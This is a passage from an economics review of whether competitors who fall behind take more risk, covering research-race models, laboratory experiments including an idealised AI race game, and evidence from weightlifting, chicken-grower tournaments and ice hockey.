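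Cabral conjectures that a leader who sees the laggard's choice first has a further advantage, since it can copy that choice and keep the gap fixed, while a laggard who sees the leader's choice first can make sure to differ. His conclusion also requires rivals' results to be equally correlated on either path. If they were more closely correlated on the less promising path, the leader might choose that path, and the gap might shrink on average.

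In Das and Klein's model, the weaker firm can stay too long on the same method as the stronger one. Two firms choose between a traditional method with a known success rate and an innovative method that may be good or may never work. Each can see what the other is doing, so a failure by one makes both more pessimistic about the innovative method. Their example is Alzheimer's research, where companies learn from their competitors' failed clinical trials.

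Suppose the traditional method succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the innovative method, if good, at 0.5 a year for the stronger firm and 0.2 for the weaker. If each firm wanted only to make its own breakthrough as fast as possible, the stronger would use the innovative method while the chance that it was good exceeded 20%, and the weaker while it exceeded 50%. Das and Klein find that when patents give the winner most of the reward, the weaker firm keeps using the innovative method below 50%. Each of its failures also lowers the stronger firm's confidence in the method, so the stronger firm gives up sooner on the method it is better at. The weaker firm therefore slows its own research to discourage its rival.

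The two models differ in what the firms learn. In Cabral's model, the firms know the success rates and cannot use one period's result to predict the next, so copying the leader only keeps the gap fixed. In Das and Klein's model, neither firm has a head start, but the weaker one can change its rival's beliefs by working on the same method. Whether a disadvantaged firm chooses a different method therefore depends partly on how much rivals learn from each other's failures.

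### Gambling, then dropping out

Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, adds the option to quit. Two firms pay a running cost to stay in the race, and a firm that drops out cannot return. The safe method gives steady progress, while the risky one gives random progress that may be faster or slower on average. Only the current leader can make the final discovery, so the trailing firm must overtake it before it can win.

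A laggard in this model gambles for as long as it stays in the race, however bad the gamble is on average, and drops out once the gap reaches a certain size. If it played safe, the leader could also play safe, and the gap would never change. The laggard would then keep paying the running cost with no chance of winning, so it would do better to quit.

The leader's behaviour depends on the average return of the risky method. Let π be the average progress it adds per year compared with the safe method, and σ the standard deviation of its yearly progress. Liu calls the return low if π is zero or negative. It is high if

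π/σ ≥ ½ √(*r* + λ) × *f*(φ), where *f*(φ) = √(2φ(√(φ² + 8) + φ) − 8) / (√(φ² + 8) + φ)

and medium if it is positive but below this threshold. Here *r* is the yearly discount rate, λ is the leader's yearly rate of success, and φ is the profitability of the race. Profitability is the prize multiplied by λ and divided by the yearly cost of staying in.

With a discount rate of 0.05, a success rate of 0.2 and a profitability of 2, the square root of *r* + λ is 0.5, and *f*(2) is 3.722/5.464, or 0.681. The risky method therefore has a high return if it adds at least 0.25 × 0.681, or about 0.17, standard deviations to average yearly progress. Solving Liu's equations for these values gives the following results, with gaps in multiples of σ.

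| Yearly average added by the risky method (π/σ) | What the leader does | Gap at which the laggard quits |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Plays safe | 0.92 |
| −0.5 | Plays safe | 1.04 |
| 0 | Plays safe | 1.18 |
| +0.1 | Plays safe up to a lead of 0.63, then gambles | 1.48 |
| +0.17 or more | Always gambles | 1.66 |

In every row, the laggard uses the risky method until it quits. Even when that method lowers average progress by a full standard deviation each year, the laggard quits at a gap only about a fifth smaller than when the method doesn't lower average progress.

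The leader plays safe when the risky method has a low return, because the method offers no average gain and endangers its lead, but it chooses the risky method when the return is high, because the extra progress is worth the risk.

With a medium return, a leader with a small lead rejects the risky method even though it is faster on average, because the leader has much to lose if the laggard catches up. The leader switches to the risky method when the laggard is close to quitting, because a lucky result would then make the laggard quit and an unlucky one would still leave the leader well in front. The laggard is also gambling at this point, to catch up.

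The leader's opposite choices follow from its value function. More variable progress hurts the leader where the function is concave, while faster average progress helps it wherever a larger lead is worth more. In Liu's equations, the curvature falls to zero at the gap where the laggard quits, but a larger lead is still worth more there. Close to that gap, the leader therefore gambles if doing so raises its average progress at all.

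The gap at which a laggard quits grows with the reward. If a larger prize raised profitability in the example from 2 to 10, a laggard whose risky method had the same average as the safe one would quit at a gap of 3.27σ instead of 1.18σ. A higher success rate has mixed effects, because it makes the race more profitable but leaves the laggard less time to catch up. If the risky method has almost no spread, the laggard quits as soon as it is slightly behind. Older models of patent races gave this result because their laggards could not choose a risky method.

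Liu also asks how an organiser should divide a fixed budget between a winner's prize and a loser's prize to get the discovery as soon as possible. In this version the laggard can succeed too, but at a lower rate. Two firms succeed sooner than one, so the organiser wants to keep both in the race. With a small budget it should give everything to the winner, which makes the laggard stay longer. With a larger one it should split the money almost equally, so that neither firm ever quits. If the leader succeeds at a rate of 0.2, the laggard at 0.1 and each pays 1 a year, the organiser should switch to the near-equal split at a budget of about 6.7. Nutz and Zhang instead advise an organiser interested only in the best result to always use winner-take-all prizes. Their contestants cannot drop out, so they need not be paid to stay.

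These equilibria are the only ones that satisfy the standard equations for this kind of game, but Liu leaves open whether other equilibria exist. The results also depend on the assumption that a firm has no chance of success, or a lower one, until it takes the lead. Without this assumption, a laggard could make the discovery as easily as the leader and would have no need to catch up.

### When the usual method costs too much

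In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews (2016) gives a reason unrelated to spread for a laggard to try an unusual method. His example is the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. By the mid-1980s, most scientists in the field expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, instead tried perovskites, a family of oxides. Their compound superconducted at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record.

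Neither Bednorz nor Müller was an expert in organic compounds, and catching up would have taken them longer as other scientists learned more about these materials. According to Andrews, they therefore gave up relatively little by trying an idea that looked crazy to specialists. The story illustrates the mechanism, but it doesn't show that unusual methods usually succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that historians of science rarely record failed attempts, so nobody knows how many outsiders tried something odd and found nothing.

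In Andrews's model, two firms compete to make better versions of a product. The leader earns a profit that grows with the gap, and the laggard earns nothing. A firm can use a standard technology or a "crazy" one, which is less likely to succeed for the same effort. The standard technology becomes more expensive the further behind a firm is, because the firm must first learn what the leader knows, while the crazy one costs the same at any gap. A single success with either technology puts the laggard one step ahead of the leader.

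The laggard switches to the crazy technology once the gap reaches a certain size and keeps using it until it succeeds. If the chance of success rises with the square root of effort and the crazy technology is half as effective, matching the standard technology's chance of success takes four times the effort. The laggard therefore switches once a unit of standard effort costs more than four times as much as a unit of crazy effort.

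Without the crazy technology, the laggard in this model works less as it falls further behind, and eventually stops. The leader also slows down, because it has less to fear and each extra step adds less profit. With the crazy technology, the laggard never drops out, and its effort stops falling once it has switched. Liu's laggard quits because it has to make up the whole gap, but Andrews's keeps going because one success can put it ahead from any distance.

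The crazy technology also affects firms not using it. Falling far behind hurts a firm less when a cheap alternative exists, so a laggard works less hard to avoid it. The leader also works less, because it can no longer discourage its rival completely and so gains less from a large lead. In Andrews's simulations, making the crazy technology slightly cheaper reduces both firms' effort when the gap is small. The lower cost can also reduce the total time firms spend using the technology, because they fall far behind less often and recover faster when they do.

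The laggards in this model and in the earlier ones may look the same to an outside observer, since each tries something its rival does not, but their reasons differ. Liu's laggard would ignore an unusual method that had no spread in its outcomes, while Andrews's would adopt one if it were cheap enough. A subsidy that helped laggards learn the standard technology could bring Andrews's laggard back to it, but would not stop a laggard that gambles because steady progress cannot close the gap. To show that trailing firms are seeking variance, researchers therefore need to know both that the firms choose unconventional research and what the conventional method would have cost them.

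### Two firms, a visible gap and private losses

All the models with a gap between competitors have only two of them. Cabral compares his race to sailing, where the leader of a two-boat race should stay close to the other boat and copy its moves. With more boats the best strategy is much more complicated, and he suspects that the same is true of research. A leader cannot copy two rivals who have chosen different paths, and a firm in second place has one rival to catch and another to hold off. The one-off contests described earlier suggest that a large field with few prizes would also make firms near the front take risks, but these race models do not test that.

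The firms also know exactly how large the gap is. In practice, companies keep unfinished research secret and may announce only their successes. A trailing firm may then misjudge its position, like the overconfident contestant described earlier, and may quit too soon if it overestimates the gap. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) cites work by Hopenhayn and Squintani in which rivals cannot see each other's progress.

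Finally, a failed gamble in these models harms only the firm that takes it. A laggard that fails slips further behind, pays its costs and may drop out, while its rival benefits. Firms have no reason to hold back to protect others, or to slow down when they are ahead because a rival is reckless. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), racing can also cause a disaster that harms both firms, and in one equilibrium the leader slows down while the follower races until it catches up.

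## Laboratory experiments

The models' predictions depend on the size of the gap, the number of prizes and what the contestants know, which outsiders can seldom measure in a real contest. In a laboratory, researchers set these conditions themselves. They can give one participant a head start, state the odds of each method and decide whether pay depends on rank. If they assign the conditions at random, a systematic difference in behaviour comes from the conditions rather than from the kind of person who ends up behind.

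### Trailing participants who can choose their risk

In *Task difficulty, incentive effects, and the selection of high-variance strategies*, Vandegrift and Brown (2003) studied whether weaker contestants in a tournament choose riskier strategies and whether this depends on task difficulty. According to Brookins and colleagues, low-ability participants chose high-risk strategies more often, but only in a simpler task.

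One possible reason is that luck already has a large effect on the results of a hard task, so a gamble adds little. Suppose a contestant is 2 units behind, as in the worked example, and can take a gamble that raises the variance of the final difference by 3. If the standard deviation without the gamble is 1, the gamble raises the chance of winning from 2.3% to 15.9%. If it is 4, the same gamble raises the chance only from 30.9% to 32.3%, so the contestant has little reason to take it. Another possible reason is that weak participants find it harder to tell that they are weak when everyone does badly.

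When the experimenter assigns the head start, both contestants know exactly who is ahead, which avoids this second problem. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, analysed a two-person tournament of this kind and then ran it in a laboratory. Both contestants choose simultaneously between a safe and a risky strategy, and the results of the two risky strategies may be correlated to any degree. In the model, behaviour depends heavily on that correlation and on the size of the lead.

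A simple case shows why the correlation matters. Suppose the safe method gives a fixed result, the risky one has the same average with a standard deviation of 2, and the laggard is 2 units behind. If both competitors play safe, the laggard never wins. Its chances in the other cases are as follows.

| Correlation between the two risky results | Laggard wins if only one gambles | Laggard wins if both gamble |
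|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.9 | 15.9% | 1.3% |

When the outcomes of the two gambles are uncorrelated, the laggard does better by gambling, whatever the leader does, and the leader does better by playing safe, which is the usual prediction. Above a correlation of 0.5, the leader would rather copy a gamble than play safe, because two gambles that succeed and fail together leave the gap almost unchanged. The laggard wants to do the opposite of the leader, as in Cabral's example of the two ceramics. At a correlation of 0.9, each side gambles about 52% of the time in equilibrium, and the laggard wins 8.3% of contests. A researcher comparing leaders with laggards at that correlation would find no difference in risk-taking, even though both were playing optimally.

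When the risky method is also better on average, the leader's best choice depends on the size of its lead. If the risky method adds 1 unit on average and the competitors' risky results are independent, the leader should gamble when the laggard does if its lead is below about 3.4 units, and play safe if its lead is larger. With a lead of 2 units, the leader wins 76% of the time by gambling and 69% by playing safe.

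Nieken and Sliwka's participants mostly behaved as the model predicted. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, summarise the result as laggards tending to take higher risks. This is the cleanest support for the basic prediction, because the experimenters assigned the lead. But the experiment covered only a single decision, so nobody could later change course or quit.

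Other experiments repeat the choice and show participants how they are doing. In one that Eriksen and Kvaløy published in 2014, described by Brookins and colleagues, participants decided how much to invest in a simple lottery, and the experimenters varied how often participants saw results. More frequent feedback made people invest less under ordinary pay but more under competitive pay.

A well-known explanation for the first half of that result is that people dislike losses and notice them one at a time. Suppose a bet loses the stake two times in three and otherwise gains 2.5 times the stake. Someone who checks after every bet sees a loss 67% of the time, but someone who checks only after three equal bets sees an overall loss 30% of the time, so the investment feels much safer to them. In a tournament, participants who get frequent feedback also learn whether they are behind, and this evidently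 mattered more. Brookins and colleagues count the experiment among those in which followers take more risk and leaders less.

According to Embrey and colleagues, a 2018 experiment by Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel found that finance professionals choosing repeatedly between investments took more risk both when rank determined pay and when they saw a ranking that did not affect pay. Students took more risk only when rank determined pay. Among laboratory subjects, the professionals are the most similar to the managers in the tournament hypothesis that funds trailing at mid-year raise their risk more than leading ones.

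This seems to conflict with the experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler described earlier, in which student followers went for long shots whether or not the pay was competitive. The two experiments may measure different things, since a preference for a small chance of a large gain is not the same as a preference for more risk overall. In both experiments, taking risk also raised the expected return, as it does in the lottery above, which gains a sixth of the stake on average. A risk-neutral participant would therefore choose to invest more even without falling behind, so finding that participants invest more after falling behind does not show that laggards will accept a lower expected return for a wider spread of outcomes.

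### Gambling that the prize does not explain

Embrey and colleagues built a laboratory version of Seel and Strack's stopping contest. Each player's stock started at 15 and moved by one unit every quarter of a second. A downward move was more likely than an upward one, so continuing to play lowered the stock's expected value. Participants could press a button to stop, or set levels at which the program would stop for them, and the contest lasted at most 90 seconds. The player with the higher final value won 150 units of experimental currency, worth €1.50.

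The theory predicts that players will keep going even though the odds are against them, and that they will lose most when the downward drift is moderate. Embrey and colleagues gave different participants a slight, moderate or extreme downward drift, and both predictions held. Losses at the moderate drift exceeded those at the other drifts by at least as much as the model predicted.

Each participant also did the task alone, as a lottery with no opponent, where the standard theory of choice under risk predicts stopping immediately. Behaviour was similar to that in the contest. With the extreme drift, participants were even less likely to stop at once when playing alone than when competing. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people value gambling for its own sake and that contest pay may crowd out this motive. At the moderate drift, where the prize gives the strongest reason to continue, participants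 were less willing to stop immediately in the contest than alone. Some of the risk-taking was therefore strategic, but with only the contest data, all of it would have been attributed to the prize.

In a working paper on excessive risk-taking, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) hypothesize that competition by itself induces risk-taking, even without overconfidence or badly designed pay. Their 2017 tournament supports this. Participants took more risk when they faced more competitors and when they heard what the previous round's winner had earned.

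Hvide's model predicts that competitors will take maximum risk and make little effort. Brookins and colleagues report that Nieken tested this in 2010 and found that participants worked less when luck played a larger part, as predicted, but did not choose the highest level of risk.

### Races in which people play too safe

In the experiments above, people mostly gamble too much, but in some races with many turns they gamble too little. In *Hold or roll*, Seale, Stein and Rapoport (2014) studied what they call jeopardy race games. On each turn a player can *hold*, which keeps the resources already accumulated and passes the turn to the rival, or *roll*, which may add more but risks a temporary setback. In three experiments, participants held more often than they would in equilibrium.

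Whether a player should hold or roll depends on how close the rival is to winning. Suppose each roll is a coin toss that either adds one step or wipes out the steps gained this turn and passes play to the rival. A player has gained two steps this turn and needs one more to win. If the rival has an even chance of winning on each of her turns, the player wins 33% of the time by holding and 56% by rolling. If the rival's chance is one in ten per turn, the player wins 82% of the time by holding and 78% by rolling. Holding too often therefore reduces a player's chance of winning most when the rival is about to finish, which is when, in theory, the player would gamble.

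The bias shrank substantially when participants had to commit in advance to how long they would keep rolling. The risk was the same either way, so a general dislike of risk is an unlikely explanation. People seem to stop because they decide again after each success, when they have something to lose.

Tenorio and Cason, in *To Spin or Not to Spin?*, found a related bias among contestants on the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Contestants take turns to spin a wheel once or twice, and the highest total that doesn't exceed a limit wins. Both on television and in a laboratory version, players often departed from the best strategy when the decision was difficult. Their errors fitted a preference for losing through inaction, by standing on a low total and being beaten, over losing through action, by spinning again and going over the limit.

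A tendency toward inaction may also explain part of the difference between these games and the stopping contest that Embrey and colleagues used. On the wheel, the risky choice requires an action, whereas in the stopping contest the value keeps moving until the player stops it, so doing nothing is the gamble. If people lean toward inaction in both, they will look timid on the wheel and reckless in the stopping contest. Outside the laboratory, the bias would favor whichever course, conventional or risky, continues by default.

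### Patent races and effort

Economists have also studied multi-stage research races in the laboratory, although participants there usually choose how much to invest, not how risky a method to use. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1987 patent race model and found limited support for it. As predicted, tied competitors invested more as they neared the end, but participants in general invested more the further they had progressed, which the model doesn't explain. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap between competitors in the way the model predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers, provided the followers were not far behind, and a widening gap did not leave the leader competing alone.

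A more recent race experiment produced results closer to standard theory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired participants anonymously in races with no fixed end and varied their starting positions and the distance to the target. Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Participants who started behind won less often. Players also invested more after a round in which knowledge spilled over from one competitor to the other, which suggests that a laggard who can learn from the leader is less likely to give up.

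These two experiments are more informative about dropping out than about gambling. In the older models without a risky method, a laggard stops as soon as it is slightly behind, but Zizzo's followers kept investing at roughly the leader's level in such positions. Neither experiment shows whether followers would have chosen a riskier method if one had been available, which is the choice that matters in Liu's model.

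### Working faster by checking less

Brookins and colleagues ran an experiment on a different decision, how much to check before acting. Participants took the role of financial analysts and forecast the majority colour of 15 face-down cards, each equally likely to be red or green. Turning cards over made a forecast more accurate but used up resources that could have gone into further forecasts.

A player who guesses without turning over any cards is right half the time. One card raises this to about 60% and five cards to about 71%, so each additional card adds less. Participants who turn over few cards make many forecasts, but each is less reliable. This is close to corner-cutting as defined earlier, since the player gains speed by skipping checks.

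Participants paid by rank gathered more evidence than those paid for their own results when they knew nothing about their peers, but less when they could see their peers' strategies or scores. Among those paid by rank, seeing both strategies and scores reduced evidence gathering, while seeing either alone had little effect. Among those paid for their own results, seeing either alone increased evidence gathering, while seeing both had no effect. When participants could see how others were doing, those paid by rank also responded somewhat to their own position, while those paid for their own results did not.

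Competition reduced checking only when participants could see their rivals and connect the rivals' methods with their success, as is possible when rivals publish their results and describe their methods. However, participants did not simply imitate one another, and strategies within a group did not converge over time.

### An experiment framed as an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether competitors who fall behind neglect safety. The experiment paired online recruits as rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy". Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

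In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more units of experimental currency per round than Safe, whatever the rival chose (2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one). The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

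At the end of the race, players who had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything. Between rounds, the players saw each other's moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

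Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected choices in the race to reflect each person's general taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, the two groups chose Unsafe at almost the same rate, and the gamble a participant picked did not predict how that person raced.

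| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Share of Unsafe choices | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 67 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 24 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 58 |

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. Its members played Unsafe more often than the other two groups, by a small to moderate margin that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 in each comparison). But they took part in a separate wave and came from a different mix of countries. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

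The title's claim about falling behind comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan in advance and label as exploratory. They estimated how the odds of playing Unsafe vary with the player's lead, the two players' previous moves and combinations of these. When the model also includes each player's first-round choice, the coefficient on the lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048). At that value, a player who would otherwise play Unsafe half the time plays it about 57% of the time when one step behind. Without the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). In the mixed-effects model they specified in advance, it is −0.286 (p = 0.064).

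Even this estimate applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the player chose Unsafe, an additional term of +0.466 reverses the direction. Adding up the coefficients gives the following pattern, which is rough because several terms have wide margins of error.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
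| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −7% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just played Safe became more inclined to play Unsafe as they fell behind, but players who had just played Unsafe became less inclined to. In a simpler regression, where the effect of the lead does not depend on the previous choice, the coefficient on the lead is slightly positive. It is 0.065 when the regression includes the first-round choice and 0.106 when it does not, and neither is significant at the usual level. The experiment therefore provides weak evidence that falling behind leads some players to play Unsafe, and no evidence that it does so in general.

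The results are hard to interpret partly because the players created the gap themselves. Players inclined to choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so and then keep choosing it, which makes leaders appear more prone to risk and may hide a real effect of falling behind. Controlling for the first-round choice removes some of this bias and makes the coefficient on the lead more negative. It would be better to start some players a step behind at random, as Kassab and Xie did with their starting positions.

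The rival's last move is a stronger predictor. In the same full regression, its coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), enough to raise the chance of playing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%, and it is larger in the simpler versions. This looks like the copying seen in repeated games where each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. The effect is not entirely robust either. In the mixed-effects model, which allows some pairs to play Unsafe more often than others throughout, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). The strongest predictor in that model is the player's own last move, and playing Unsafe tends to reduce the chance of playing it next time.

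Two features of the design limit how the effect of position can be interpreted. First, Unsafe is faster than Safe but no more variable, since it always moves a player 1.5 steps, so the experiment tests corner-cutting, not variance-seeking. Second, as in the worked example, extra speed is worth most when the race is close. If the current round turns out to be the last, and the setback is ignored, Unsafe is worth 50 units to a level player whatever the rival does, since it turns a tie into a win or a loss into a tie. For a player half a step behind, it is worth 50 only if the rival plays Safe, and for a player half a step ahead, only if the rival plays Unsafe. For a player a full step behind or ahead, it changes nothing. The incentive from the prize is therefore strongest for level players, and a regression with a single slope for the lead cannot detect this peak.

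Second, only players who win or tie can suffer the setback. A player who is certain to lose can therefore gain an extra 1.4 units each round by playing Unsafe, at no risk. A player who is certain to win after nine rounds, with about 110 units at stake, loses about 11 units in expectation for each Unsafe move when the maximum risk is 90%, about 7 when it is 60%, and about 1.2, slightly less than the gain, when it is 10%. Laggards could thus play Unsafe more often than leaders just for the extra units, even if they neither hoped to catch up nor feared falling behind.

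At the maximum setback risk of 90%, losing can earn more than winning. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. The second player stays half a step behind for the whole race and earns 16.6 units on average. The winner earns 118.4 before the setback but keeps it only one time in ten, for an average of 11.8. Fernández Domingos and Han also note in their analysis of the game that deliberately staying behind becomes safer once the risk is high enough. In real technology races, a careless developer can usually harm itself and others whether or not it comes first, so an experiment that applied the setback to losers too would be a fairer test.

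Fernández Domingos and Han also fit an evolutionary model in which people copy successful strategies, such as always playing Unsafe or starting with Safe and then matching the rival. The model reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups. However, it fits best when people respond only very weakly to differences in payoff, and the strategies were chosen using the same data, so the fit is not independent confirmation. The experiment also does not establish their conclusion that policy should reduce competitive pressure. Only the setback risk varied between groups. Every participant had a rival and faced the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the extra 1.4 units per round.

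### Stakes, organisations and time

In all these experiments the researchers know the odds, so they can calculate what a contestant should do and identify when someone has gambled too much or held back too often. Knoeber and Thurman, who studied chicken farmers, and the economists who study fund managers have to infer from the results which methods were available to the competitors. Experimenters can also remove the rival or the prize to see whether the behaviour stops. Embrey and colleagues did this and found that much of it continued.

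The sums at stake are small, a few pounds or euros per person. That may matter less than it seems for some kinds of error, since Tenorio and Cason found much the same mistakes with television prizes as with laboratory payments. It matters more for the condition that a heavy defeat should be little worse than a narrow one. Participants who fail lose a bonus but keep their fixed fee, and no experiment described here can put anyone in the position of a firm that would go bankrupt. In this respect, laboratory conditions favour risk-taking.

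The participants also decide alone and for their own benefit. In a company, researchers propose projects, managers approve them and shareholders bear the losses, and any of them may block a gamble that the others want. Even among individuals, the results depend on who takes part, since Kirchler's professionals and students behaved differently.

Time is the hardest thing to reproduce. The AI race lasted between nine and ten rounds on average, in a session of about 20 minutes. A firm that is behind may have years to copy the leader, hire its staff, raise money or change its aims, and the participants could do none of these things. Their instructions also stated the probability that an untried method would work. A real laggard has to estimate this probability, often from a few failures whose causes are unclear, and may learn only afterwards whether the gamble was a good one.

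## Sports and farm tournaments

Studies of competitive sport and some farm contracts avoid several weaknesses of laboratory experiments. The contestants have practised for years, and a medal or a large part of their income depends on the result. Officials or companies record each contestant's rank and output, often repeatedly, so researchers can compare the same person's behaviour in different positions. However, nobody assigns those positions at random, and in most of these settings researchers see only the result and have to infer how much risk the contestant meant to take.

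### Weightlifters just behind the medals

In weightlifting, athletes must publicly announce each weight before they try to lift it. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used 41,550 records of attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has three attempts at the snatch, in which they lift the bar overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, in which they stop the bar at the shoulders on the way. The final score is the sum of the athlete's best successful lift of each kind, and the top three win medals. A public board shows every attempt, so athletes know their interim rank, which is their position at that stage of the competition. An athlete's highest and lowest interim ranks in a single competition are 6.4 places apart on average.

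Announcing a heavier weight is riskier because the lift adds more to the score if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points. Athletes complete only 40% of their last snatch attempts and 32% of their last clean and jerk attempts.

Genakos and Pagliero compare each weightlifter's attempts within one competition, because stronger athletes both rank higher and lift more, and comparing leaders with laggards would mix up ability and risk-taking. They allow for the previous weight and whether that lift succeeded. Announced weights rise from first place to sixth and then fall. In sixth place, an athlete announces at least 1.8 kg more than in first, which is half the average increase from one attempt to the next. The difference from first place disappears somewhere between eleventh and seventeenth place, depending on the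 estimation method.

Two further results suggest that athletes respond to what they could win or lose. The largest differences between neighbouring ranks are between first and second (0.40 kg) and between third and fourth (0.24 kg). An athlete who drops from third to fourth loses a medal position. A simple dislike of being behind would not explain why this drop matters more than the drop from fourth to fifth, though prospect theory could if athletes treat a medal as their reference point. Athletes also announce 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival above is close and the rival below is far away, and 1.2 kg less when the reverse is true. The research-race models similarly predict that a contestant gambles when the gain from moving up a step is larger than the loss from slipping one.

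Weightlifters just behind the leaders gamble more than those far back. Genakos and Pagliero's explanation is that lifters further down the ranking are less likely to catch up, and the rewards there differ little from one place to the next. A successful lift moves an athlete in tenth place up by 1.6 places on average, and one in twentieth place by 3.7, so neither is likely to reach a medal. The sport also limits the size of the gamble, because a lifter who is 20 kg short of a medal would have no realistic chance of lifting an extra 20 kg. Liu's model of a research race has no such limit, and its laggard keeps gambling until it drops out.

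### What the heavier lift costs

Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by 1.2 percentage points, so the extra 1.8 kg lowers a sixth-placed athlete's chance by only about 2 percentage points. Whether the heavier attempt lowers the average result depends on what the athlete has already lifted. Suppose an athlete has lifted 125 kg and has a 40% chance of lifting 128 kg on the last snatch attempt. That attempt adds 1.2 kg to the score on average. An attempt at 129.8 kg succeeds 37.8% of the time and adds 1.8 kg on average, so the riskier choice also gives a higher average result. An athlete who has failed both earlier attempts scores nothing after another failure, so with the same chances of success, the heavier weight lowers the average result from 51.2 kg to 49.1 kg.

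These sums are rough, because the chance of success probably falls faster near an athlete's limit, but they show that announcing a heavier weight does not always lower the athlete's average result. Genakos and Pagliero treat heavier announcements as gambles that a cautious person would refuse, but this fits the athlete without a successful lift much better than the one who has already lifted 125 kg. The study is strong evidence that trailing contestants take more risk, and weaker evidence that they accept a lower average result to do so.

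Interim rank also affects how well athletes lift. At the same announced weight, an athlete is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero find that tiredness does not account for this and suggest that pressure near the top makes athletes perform worse. Athletes in sixth place also try heavier weights than leaders, but this lowers their chance of success by only 2 percentage points, so they still fail less often. A researcher who looked only at failure rates would therefore wrongly conclude that leaders take more risk.

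### Chicken growers whose pay depends on rank

Knoeber and Thurman (1994), in *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, had records of what chicken growers produced but not of how much risk they intended to take. According to *Turniertheorie*, Kirstein's (2009) lecture slides on the study, a company supplied chicks, feed and medical care to 75 growers, who provided the buildings and labour. The data cover 1,174 flocks between November 1981 and December 1985.

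Until June 1984, the company ranked flocks slaughtered within ten days of one another by cost per pound of live chicken, which was mostly the cost of feed. Growers in the worst quarter of the ranking earned 2.6 cents a pound, and each better quarter earned 0.3 cents more, up to 3.5 cents. For the first few months, the lowest rate had been 2.45 cents, with the same steps between quarters. Growers performed no differently under the two pay scales, as tournament theory predicts when the differences between prizes stay the same.

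The theory also predicts that weaker growers will choose riskier methods, because a grower who usually finishes in the worst quarter cannot fall any lower. Knoeber and Thurman found that growers with worse average results also had more variable ones.

This pattern has a simpler explanation, though. A grower with poor buildings, or one who notices disease late, will have some very bad flocks, which raise both the average cost and the variation in cost even if the grower never chose to gamble. A change in the contract can help separate the two explanations. From June 1984, the company paid 3.2 cents a pound for an average result and adjusted the rate in proportion to how far a grower's cost was above or below the average. Good and bad flocks then largely cancel out, so weaker growers should have stopped gambling. According to Kirstein, the data did not confirm this.

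She suggests this may be because the new contract guaranteed at least 2.6 cents. Suppose a weak grower usually earned 2.7 cents, and a risky method was equally likely to raise or lower this by 0.4 cents. The average would stay at 2.7 cents without the guarantee, but with it the grower would earn either 3.1 or 2.6 cents, an average of 2.85. The weakest growers therefore still had a reason to gamble, while those with average results did not. But weak growers' results would also have stayed more variable after the change if those growers were simply more erratic. The study is consistent with variance-seeking but cannot rule out this other explanation. The lifters provide better evidence because their choices are on record.

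The company also tried to make its contests more even. It gave better growers larger flocks, which tend to produce worse results, and it influenced who competed against whom by timing its deliveries. It did both to a lesser extent under the proportional contract. These practices would also have weakened the incentive to gamble by narrowing the gap between growers, so the difference in variation might have been larger without them.

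### Goalkeepers who leave the ice too late

In ice hockey, outsiders can see when a trailing team gambles by replacing its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, and they can estimate when it should. Asness and Brown calculate that a team should do this with 6 minutes 10 seconds left if it is one goal behind, and with 13 minutes left if it is two behind, as iNFOnews reports in *NHL teams are pulling the goalie earlier*. National Hockey League coaches were waiting until fewer than two minutes remained, and often until the last minute, according to a university release about the study on Newswise.

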